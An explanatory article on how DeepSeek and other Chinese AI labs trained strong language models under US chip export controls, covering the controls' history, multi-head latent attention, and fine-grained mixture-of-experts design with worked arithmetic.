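# Efficiency innovation under compute scarcity at DeepSeek and other export-controlled AI labs

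## Chips, export controls and how training cost is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get their abilities from an enormous amount of arithmetic, most of which runs on specialised chips from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China. Chinese companies have still kept producing strong models, with far less computing power than the leading American labs have, and they have published many of their methods.

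DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. Within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Part of the surprise was the training cost. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, in 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Whether that figure is small depends on what it covers and what the chips were doing in those hours.

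### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through several dozen layers. It then uses the result to compute a probability for every possible next token. The layers' calculations use the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training.

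Almost every large language model uses a design called the transformer, in which a layer has two parts. In the first part, attention, each token draws information from earlier tokens. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update token t, it takes the dot product of t's query with the key of every token s up to and including t. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it comes out large when they point the same way.) The layer turns these products into weights that sum to one, and token t receives the weighted sum of the values:

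output(t) = Σ a(t,s) · v(s), where a(t,s) is proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s) / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. In "Anna forgot her keys, so she went back for them", a layer can put most of the weight for "them" on "keys". Each layer runs many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, with different queries, keys and values.

The second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. Some models split it into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Such a mixture-of-experts model can have hundreds of billions of parameters but use only a small fraction of them, the active parameters, for each token.

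A model generates text one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These keys and values do not change, so the software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. Every token adds to the cache in every layer, and each conversation on a chip has its own cache.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, backpropagation works out how a small change to each parameter would have changed the error, and the training program adjusts all the parameters slightly. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant by training it on good answers and using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones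 more likely. Because the model has to write those answers, post-training uses compute to run the model as well as to train it.

### Arithmetic, memory and links

Engineers measure the amount of arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). "Compute" can mean either the arithmetic or the chips that perform it.

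A chip's arithmetic speed is of little use if data reaches it slowly. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, can perform 989 trillion operations a second on numbers in the 16-bit BF16 format and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. It therefore has to perform about 300 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units fully used. Pre-training reaches this ratio because the chip can fetch a parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens. To generate one new token, however, the chip fetches every active parameter, at two bytes each, and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. Companies raise the ratio by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each parameter it fetches for all of them. This does not work for the KV cache, because each user's is different.

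Training speed also depends on how quickly chips can exchange data. No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so thousands work together and combine their parameter adjustments after every batch. When different chips hold different layers, they also pass intermediate vectors from one layer to the next. In a mixture-of-experts model, they send tokens to and from the chips that hold the relevant experts. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data from another.

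Nvidia published the following figures for the five chips that matter most here. Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips in the same server. Connections between servers are slower.

| Chip | Speed in BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | Free until October 2022 |
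| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | Never free |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | Case-by-case licence since January 2026 |

### From parameters and tokens to dollars

A simple rule gives the arithmetic of a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. To make its prediction, the model uses each active parameter for two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation takes about four more, because it has to work out the effect of changes in both the parameters and the vectors that pass between layers. The rule leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which adds little computation for short texts but a lot for very long ones.

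Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. An H800 could in principle do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but real runs lose time to memory access and communication between chips. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak speed that goes into the useful arithmetic of training. At 40% MFU, the chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run takes 150 million chip-seconds, or roughly 42,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish in under two days, and the run would cost about $83,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

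A lab can lower that cost by getting the same quality from fewer active parameters or fewer tokens, which reduces the FLOP. It can also raise utilisation, which reduces the hours needed for the same FLOP, or use a less precise number format, which the same chip processes faster.

The calculation covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. A lab's R&D compute includes that run as well as the earlier experiments, failed attempts and making of training data. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the final run. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher quoted by CSIS, calls the final run alone "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost", though a useful measure of how efficiently the model learned.

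### The controls, by date

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. The chip rules took effect two weeks later (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). They covered chips that met two thresholds, a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022) and a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An A100 has links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second and a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, so it narrowly met both thresholds and fell under the ban.

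The controls applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds, so bringing a chip below one of them was enough to escape. According to CSIS, American officials had assumed that Nvidia would need years to produce a new chip for China, and that Chinese buyers would have to fall back on the 2017 V100. But Nvidia's chips contain fuses that the company can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off defective parts. Nvidia used them to slow the A100's links to other chips and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, needed only minor re-engineering. Chinese labs could still buy nearly all the computing power they wanted, but with slower links between chips. Nvidia's sales to China over the following year exceeded $9 billion, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI.

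The same package restricted the equipment for making advanced chips, which made a Chinese substitute harder to produce.

Former officials told CSIS that the administration knew by December 2022 that the rule was not working as intended. The Bureau revised it on 17 October 2023, removing link speed as a criterion (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Under the revised rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, whatever its link speed. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed one if its performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks officials probably added the lower threshold because buyers could otherwise make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

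The new rule barred exports of the H800, which had been on the market for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress. Chinese labs were now short of chips themselves. They had their stockpiles and whatever Nvidia could design within the new limits.

Nvidia's H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9. The lightest form of control in the 2023 rules began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP above 1,600, so Nvidia had again stayed just below the thresholds. To do so, it limited the H20 to about 15% of the H100's computing speed. The thresholds did not limit memory or the links between chips, and the H20 fetches data from memory faster than the H100 does. It needs only 37 operations per byte fetched to stay busy. This combination of slow computation and fast memory makes it a weak chip for pre-training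 but a good one for running models.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed an export licence, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock-market filing. This made memory bandwidth scarce. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, though it still sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, according to its May 2025 results. By late July the administration had signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, Fortune (2025) reported.

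President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's computing speed and has far more memory, in return for a 25% payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how the chips go from factories in Taiwan to the United States for testing, where the government collects the 25% as an import tariff, and then to China. American law forbids fees in connection with export licences, so a court may strike down the arrangement if it is challenged.

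The change took effect on 15 January 2026 under the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before then, the Bureau presumed it would deny such applications. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters must certify, among other things, that shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received. A Chinese lab with a licensed supplier can therefore get much better chips than the H20, but only in limited numbers.

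Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could still rent the chips they were barred from buying. The Bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2023 rule required licences for chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and the Bureau issued new guidance on this requirement in May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported. But the rule did not stop those companies from renting chips that someone else owned. Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

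A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this rented access. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this threshold, which equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres that work as a whole count as one. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

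### The labs

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It expects the gap between its major releases to double if it loses access to overseas chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, develops video, speech and language models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Huawei builds the Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Ascend 910C has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Huawei compensates by linking 384 910C chips into one system.

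DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 to trade using machine learning. The fund bought chips for this purpose and had about 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019. By mid-2022, a few months before the first controls, it had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent 1.2 billion yuan, then about $180 million, on two data centres. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China had that many A100s, all of them large technology firms. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 A100s could train the hypothetical model above in a little over 13 hours.

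When Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023, High-Flyer supplied the chips and the money. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that funding had never been an obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*). The fund's trading experience was also useful. High-frequency traders compete over billionths of a second, and they employ engineers to find unorthodox ways to remove delays from chips and networks. People at leading American AI labs told CSIS that they also recruit from high-frequency trading.

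## Multi-head latent attention and the memory cost of each token

In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, the predecessor of V3, at a price of 1 yuan per million tokens. Competitors generally charged about a hundred times as much, according to Jianlin Su's *The Ultimate Tug-of-War between Cache and Performance* (2024). DeepSeek's technical report attributed the low price partly to a new form of attention, multi-head latent attention (MLA), though low prices can also reflect subsidies. MLA shrinks the KV cache, which a chip must read to generate each new token.

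### The cache in ordinary attention

In ordinary multi-head attention, every head stores its own key and value for every token. The size of the cache is therefore a simple product, which *RACE* (2026), a paper on cache compression, sets out:

cache in bytes = conversations × tokens in each × layers × heads × (key length + value length) × bytes per number

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads in each. If it used ordinary attention, with a key and a value of 128 numbers each per head, every token would add 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers to the cache in each layer. At two bytes per number, that is 4.0 MB per token over all the layers, or 32 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. If the parameters and working space took up half of an H800's 80 GB, the chip would have room for one such conversation.

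The chip would also be slow, because it would have to read all 32 GB to generate the next token, which takes almost 10 milliseconds. It would perform two operations on each two-byte number, or one per byte, but it needs about 300 per byte to run at full speed.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

*Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed the first remedy, multi-query attention (MQA). Each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads share one key and one value per token. In a small translation model with eight heads, this cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Quality fell slightly, with perplexity rising from 29.9 to 30.2 in a language model of similar size. (A perplexity of 30 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely words.) Shazeer also tried giving the model a single head, which raised perplexity to 31.2.

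Grouped-query attention (GQA) followed as a compromise. It divides the heads into groups, and each group shares a key and a value. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) tested it by converting T5-XXL, a Google model with ordinary attention, into MQA and GQA versions. They averaged the matrices that produce the keys and values within each group, then trained the model for another 5% of its original steps. Across summarisation, translation and question answering, the original scored 47.2 on average and took 1.51 seconds per sample. The MQA version scored 46.6 in 0.24 seconds, and a GQA version with eight groups scored 47.1 in 0.28 seconds. Smaller MQA models trained from scratch were also unstable. Their training error kept spiking, and they diverged during further training on long texts.

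*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) reports that DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model with MQA struggled on tests like MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The paper links weak results on such tests to having too few parameters in attention.

### How MLA compresses the cache

MLA gives every head its own key and value, but instead of storing them all, it stores a short vector from which the layer can compute them.

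For each token s, the layer multiplies the token's vector x(s), about 7,000 numbers long in V3, by a matrix D, a grid of parameters that turns one vector into another. The result is the latent vector c(s), which has only 512 numbers:

c(s) = D · x(s)

Each head i has two more matrices, which expand the latent vector into a key and a value of 128 numbers each:

k_i(s) = K_i · c(s) and v_i(s) = V_i · c(s)

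Training adjusts all these matrices together, so D comes to preserve the information the heads use. Unlike in MQA, the heads can have different keys and values, but all are computed from the same 512 numbers.

Expanding the latent vector of every earlier token at every step would waste much of the gain. The layer avoids this by changing the order of the multiplications. To score an earlier token, a head needs the dot product of its query with that token's key, and

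q_i(t) · (K_i c(s)) = (K_iᵀ q_i(t)) · c(s)

where K_iᵀ is K_i with its rows and columns swapped. The left side takes a matrix multiplication for every earlier token. On the right, the layer multiplies the query by K_iᵀ once and then compares the result directly with the stored latent vectors. Suppose that the query, the matrix and the latent vector were single numbers, 3, 2 and 5. Both 3 × (2 × 5) and (3 × 2) × 5 make 30, but with 1,000 earlier tokens the first order takes 2,000 multiplications and the second takes 1,001. The values allow the same shortcut: the layer adds up the weighted latent vectors first and multiplies the sum by V_i afterwards. Engineers call this absorption, because the expansion matrices merge into the neighbouring calculations for queries and outputs.

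DeepSeek uses absorption only for generating text. During training and prompt processing, its models expand the keys and values in full, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, because each expansion can then be used for many tokens at once. This takes about as much arithmetic as ordinary attention, so MLA does little to reduce the compute needed for pre-training. Its benefit comes when the model generates text, including answers generated during reinforcement learning.

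Absorption creates a problem with word order. The attention formula takes no account of where the earlier tokens stand, so most models add this information with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, or points on a plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query at position t with a key at position s then depends on the distance between them. But the rotation comes between the query and K_i:

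q_i(t) · R(t − s) K_i c(s)

Here R(t − s) is the combined rotation. It differs for every earlier token, so the layer can no longer multiply the query by K_iᵀ once and reuse the result. *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025) likewise notes that rotating the stored latent vectors would prevent the matrices from merging exactly.

DeepSeek solved this by keeping position out of the latent vector. Each token gets an extra key of 64 numbers, p(s), which carries the RoPE rotation and which all heads share. Each head has a matching extra query, r_i(t). The score is the sum of the two dot products, scaled by the combined length of 128 + 64 = 192:

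score_i(t,s) = [(K_iᵀ q_i(t)) · c(s) + r_i(t) · p(s)] / √192

Each token therefore requires storing 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer, or 1,152 bytes. Over 61 layers, that makes 70,272 bytes, about one fifty-seventh of what ordinary attention would need. The table applies the same arithmetic to each design in a model with the same number of layers and heads as V3.

| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Memory per token, all layers | 8,000-token conversations in 40 GB |
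|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 32,768 | 3,998 KB | 1 |
| GQA, eight groups | 2,048 | 250 KB | 20 |
| MLA | 576 | 70 KB | 71 |
| MQA | 256 | 31 KB | 160 |

Most of V3's rivals used GQA, so the comparison with GQA matters more in practice. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) puts the cache at 328 KB per token for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B, or 4.7 and 7.3 times V3's. Part of the gap is due to the other models having more layers. Per layer, GQA with eight groups stores 3.6 times as much as MLA.

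### Effects on model quality

DeepSeek's V2 report included ablations, experiments that train models differing in one feature. According to a summary by Raschka, who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, GQA performed worse than ordinary attention, while MLA performed much better than GQA and could slightly outperform ordinary attention.

In DeepSeek's tests, MLA surprisingly beat ordinary attention despite compressing the cache. Su investigated this in *The Road to Transformer Upgrades*, using models of about 0.9 billion parameters. MLA and ordinary attention reached the same prediction error, 2.721, although MLA stored 576 numbers per token and layer and ordinary attention stored 4,096. GQA with a cache slightly smaller than MLA's did worse, at 2.75. But a model with a single shared key and value of 256 numbers each, and RoPE on only part of the key, reached 2.711 with a cache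 of 512. That model had 5% more parameters than the MLA one, which may explain some of its lead. Su concluded that MLA probably does well because its keys are longer and only part of each key encodes position. If so, MLA beat ordinary attention in DeepSeek's tests because the ordinary attention heads had only 128 dimensions.

*TransMLA* (2025) proves that MLA can reproduce any GQA layer with a cache of the same size, while some MLA layers have no GQA equivalent. The proof covers only what MLA can represent, which a model may not learn in training.

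Zhipu ran into this difficulty when it trained MLA models with Muon, a newer method of adjusting parameters. *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's report on the model of that name, reports that the MLA models did worse than models using GQA with eight groups. They scored 48.9 against 53.3 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, and 33.5 against 38.5 on HumanEval, a programming test. Zhipu then changed Muon to treat each head's part of the expansion matrices separately, which raised the scores to 51.8 and 36.7. The report describes this as matching GQA, though MLA still trailed on three of the four tests.

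Other designs may do even better than MLA. *Multi-matrix Factorization Attention* (2024) reports lower perplexity than MLA with a smaller cache, but the design's developers ran the comparison themselves, using models with 1 billion parameters.

### The price in arithmetic and complexity

With absorption, each head compares 576 numbers per earlier token instead of 128, and adds up latent vectors of 512 numbers instead of value vectors of 128. MLA therefore does 4.25 times as much arithmetic on the cache as ordinary attention or GQA with the same number of heads. Whether this slows generation depends on the chip. The next table shows how long a chip at peak speeds takes to read one cached token in one layer, and how long it takes to do the arithmetic on it. Since a chip can do both at once, the longer of the two times limits the speed.

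| Design | H800: reading / arithmetic (nanoseconds) | H20: reading / arithmetic (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 19.6 / 0.07 | 16.4 / 0.44 |
| GQA, eight groups | 1.22 / 0.07 | 1.02 / 0.44 |
| MLA | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 1.88 |

On the H800, MLA's extra arithmetic fits into the time the chip already spends reading from memory. According to *GLM-5*, DeepSeek chose V3's number of heads to suit the H800's balance of arithmetic and memory speed. The H100 has the same balance, so MLA is not a workaround for the H800's slow links. It helps any lab that wants to serve more users per chip.

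MLA can be slower than GQA on the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory. Meng and Pan (2026) measured the effect in *GQLA* on eight H20-3e chips, which have even faster memory. They modified DeepSeek-V3.1 so that groups of heads share expansion matrices, which lets the software either use absorption or store expanded keys and values as GQA does. The expanded form generated 22% to 35% more tokens per second with the same number of conversations. The conversion worsened perplexity from 3.21 to 6.05, but average accuracy on eight tests hardly changed.

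Zhipu used a simpler fix in GLM-5. It cut the number of attention heads by a third and lengthened each head's keys from 192 numbers to 256, which reduced the computation needed for generation but left the computation for training unchanged. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) instead proposes doing the arithmetic at lower precision, with 4-bit numbers.

MLA also loses some of its advantage when several chips split a layer's heads. With GQA, each chip needs only the keys and values for its own groups, but in MLA every head uses the whole latent vector, so every chip needs a copy. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) points out that with four chips, the cache per chip is about the same for MLA as for GQA with eight groups.

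MLA's measured throughput gains over GQA are therefore smaller than the cache sizes suggest. *MLAfication* (2026) reports that converting a GQA model to MLA multiplied the number of tokens generated per second by 1.03 to 1.55. Keeping GQA and storing its cache in 8-bit numbers is a much simpler change, and it multiplied throughput by 1.09 to 1.50 in the same settings.

### Who uses it

Moonshot adopted MLA for Kimi K2, and Zhipu adopted it for GLM-5. The French company Mistral uses it in Mistral Large 3. According to Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 36 of the 138 entries in his gallery used MLA or a close variant in early December 2026, and 96 used GQA or a relative of it. The MLA group includes Kimi K3, GLM-5.4 and Tencent's Hy4, while MiniMax's M3 and most of Alibaba's Qwen models are in the GQA group.

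The choice between MLA and GQA seems to depend partly on model size. Raschka describes MLA as harder to implement and serve than GQA, and has heard from colleagues that GQA works better, or is at least easier to get right, below about 100 billion parameters. The developer Sarvam used GQA in its 30-billion-parameter model and MLA in its 105-billion-parameter one, so it evidently had the expertise for both.

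MLA stores less data per token, but the cache still grows with every token. At a million tokens, V3's cache would take up 70 GB, most of an H800's memory. For V4, which handles texts of that length, DeepSeek replaced MLA with compressed entries that each cover several tokens and serve as both key and value. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the resulting cache at about 2% of the size of a typical GQA model's.

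## Fine-grained mixture-of-experts and selective use of parameters

MLA makes a model more efficient to run but does little to reduce the compute needed for pre-training. DeepSeek reduces that compute with a mixture-of-experts design, in which V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training compute grows with the number of active parameters, so the other 634 billion give the model more capacity to store knowledge while adding almost no FLOP.

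Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied them to language models in 2017. Google then used them in several transformers, including GShard, Switch Transformer and GLaM, and Mistral followed with Mixtral (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*). Most earlier designs sent each token to one or two large experts. DeepSeek's main change was to use many more experts, each of them smaller.

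### How a token reaches its experts

A mixture-of-experts layer has a router, which decides where each token goes. Every expert i has its own vector e_i, as long as the token's vector u. The router takes the dot product of the two and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with a function σ, which gives an affinity score:

s_i = σ(u · e_i)

It picks the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that sum to one:

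g_i = s_i / (sum of the k selected scores)

The layer runs only the selected experts and adds their weighted outputs to the token's vector:

output = u + Σ g_i · E_i(u), summed over the selected experts

If k is 2 and four experts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the layer runs only the first two and weights their outputs by 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. Training adjusts the vectors e_i along with all the other parameters, so the router gradually learns which experts suit which tokens.

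V3 has ordinary feed-forward networks in its first three layers and experts in the remaining 58, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each of these 58 layers has 256 experts, of which a token uses eight, and one more that every token uses. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so together the experts hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses about 23 billion of the experts' parameters, and most of the other parameters it uses are in attention.

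### Smaller experts and shared experts

*DeepSeekMoE* starts from two weaknesses of older designs. When a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each one receives very different tokens and has to learn unrelated things. Several experts may also learn the same common knowledge, such as basic grammar, which wastes parameters.

DeepSeek addressed the first problem by splitting each expert into smaller ones. Cutting each of 16 experts into four gives 64, and a token that used two of the large experts can use eight of the small ones with the same amount of computation. The total number of parameters also stays the same, but the number of combinations the router can choose from rises from 120 (2 experts out of 16) to 4,426,165,368 (8 out of 64).

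To reduce duplication, DeepSeek set aside one or more shared experts, which process every token, bypassing the router. The shared experts can learn what is useful for all tokens, leaving the routed experts free to specialise. *DeepSeekMoE* credits an earlier version of this idea to Rajbhandari and colleagues (2022), who introduced it for engineering reasons.

DeepSeek tested the design on models with about 2 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. The table gives each model's prediction error on the Pile, a large collection of text, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

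| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Trillion FLOP per 2,000 tokens | Prediction error | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (no experts) | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.060 | 4.9 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.881 | 8.9 |
| GShard | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.867 | 10.2 |
| GShard, experts 1.5 times as large | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1.808 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.808 | 16.6 |
| Dense, 16 times the feed-forward parameters | 2.0 | 24.6 | 1.806 | 16.5 |

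DeepSeekMoE performed almost as well as a dense model of the same size while using 17% of the computation. However, the dense model was oddly proportioned, with 16 times as many feed-forward parameters as is usual for attention of its size. A better-balanced dense model might have beaten DeepSeekMoE. DeepSeek claims this result only for models of about this size and amount of training.

Ablations support splitting experts more clearly than sharing them. Performance rose when DeepSeek split 16 experts into 32 and again into 64, with total and active parameters held constant. Adding a shared expert to GShard improved most of the test scores, but the number of shared experts made little difference, with errors of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 for one, two and four. When DeepSeek switched off the shared expert in a finished model and used one more routed expert instead, the error rose to 2.414. That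 increase is weaker evidence for sharing than its size suggests, because the model had learned to rely on the shared expert for every token.

DeepSeek then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. It uses 2.8 billion parameters per token and needs 40.5% of the arithmetic of DeepSeek 7B, a dense model trained on the same text. The new model scored 64.8 on TriviaQA, against 59.7 for DeepSeek 7B, and was slightly ahead on mathematics and programming. It did worse on multiple-choice exams, scoring 45.0 against 48.2 on MMLU, which DeepSeek attributed to the model's small attention layers. It also beat Meta's LLaMA2 7B on most tests with 39.6% of the compute. Part of that lead came from DeepSeek's training text, which had more Chinese, mathematics and code, so the comparison with DeepSeek 7B is more informative.

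After training on 245 billion tokens, an unfinished 145-billion-parameter version performed about as well as the dense DeepSeek 67B with 28.5% of the computation. It was again weaker on MMLU, scoring 39.4 against 45.1.

### Keeping the experts evenly loaded

Routers tend to concentrate tokens on a few experts. An expert that happens to do slightly better early in training receives more tokens, improves more as a result, and is then selected even more often. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that rarely selected experts receive too little training signal. They therefore take up memory for little benefit. Imbalance also wastes time, because the chips that hold these experts must wait for the busier chips to finish.

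The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that the developers add to the prediction error:

penalty = α · Σ f_i · P_i, summed over all experts

Here f_i is the number of tokens that expert i receives, divided by its fair share, and P_i is its average affinity score. The penalty weights each expert's score by its load, so training lowers the scores of busy experts. This can conflict with the main task, because it discourages the router from sending a token to the best expert when that expert is busy. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, varied the penalty's strength, α, between 0 and 0.01. Weak penalties left the load badly unbalanced, and strong ones made the model's predictions noticeably worse.

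DeepSeek-V2 used three penalties to balance the load across experts, chips and communication. *The DeepSeek Series* (Mohanty, 2025) reports that the model still had to drop some tokens when experts were overloaded.

For V3, DeepSeek adopted the alternative that Wang and colleagues had developed. Each expert gets a bias b_i, and the router picks the k experts with the highest s_i + b_i. The weights g_i still come from the original scores, so the bias affects which experts run but not how much their outputs count. After each batch, the training program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. Suppose a token scores 0.60 with an overloaded expert and 0.58 with an underloaded one, and the router can pick only one of them. The gap in their biases grows by 0.002 per batch, so after 11 batches the token goes to the underloaded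 expert.

The program uses the load of past batches because balancing the current one could leak information about later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. In a method called expert choice, for example, each expert selects a fixed number of tokens. This keeps the load perfectly even, but whether an expert selects a token depends on the tokens that come after it. Wang and colleagues calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts, two per token on average, could leak 50 bits per token this way, more than enough to identify the next token.

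In its developers' tests, the bias method reduced perplexity from 9.56 to 9.50 in a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion. The effect on balance was much larger. In the smaller model, the busiest expert received 72% more than an equal share of tokens with the penalty, but only 4% more with the bias.

DeepSeek repeated the comparison at larger scale for the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. A model with 229 billion parameters, trained on 578 billion tokens, did better with the bias method on eight of ten measures. The method raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5 and its HumanEval score from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered its MMLU score from 68.3 to 67.2.

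A further experiment in the V3 report suggests that the gain comes from balancing the load over more text, whereas Wang and colleagues had attributed it to the absence of a conflicting penalty. The older penalty balances the load within each text. If every text must use all experts equally, a page of code has to go partly to experts that are better at prose. DeepSeek tried a version of the penalty that balances the load only over a whole batch, as the bias method does. In models with 1 billion parameters, the prediction error was 2.258 with the older penalty and 2.253 with either of the other methods. In models with 3 billion, it was 2.085 and 2.080. V3 did keep a very weak penalty on imbalance within single texts, to prevent extreme cases, and it dropped no tokens.

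### What V3 saved

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per active parameter and token gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training a dense model with 671 billion parameters on the same text would take about 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times as much as V3 needed. V3's pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. At the same speed per chip, the dense model would have taken 2.7 years and cost about $97 million instead of $5.3 million.

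But a dense model of that size should also be better than V3, since it would apply all its parameters to every token. Meta's dense LLaMA-3.1 405B, with fewer total parameters but 11 times as many active ones, predicts the Pile slightly better than V3, at 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548. V3 is ahead on MMLU, at 87.1 against 84.4, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, at 61.6 against 49.0. But DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in the training text, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the architecture.

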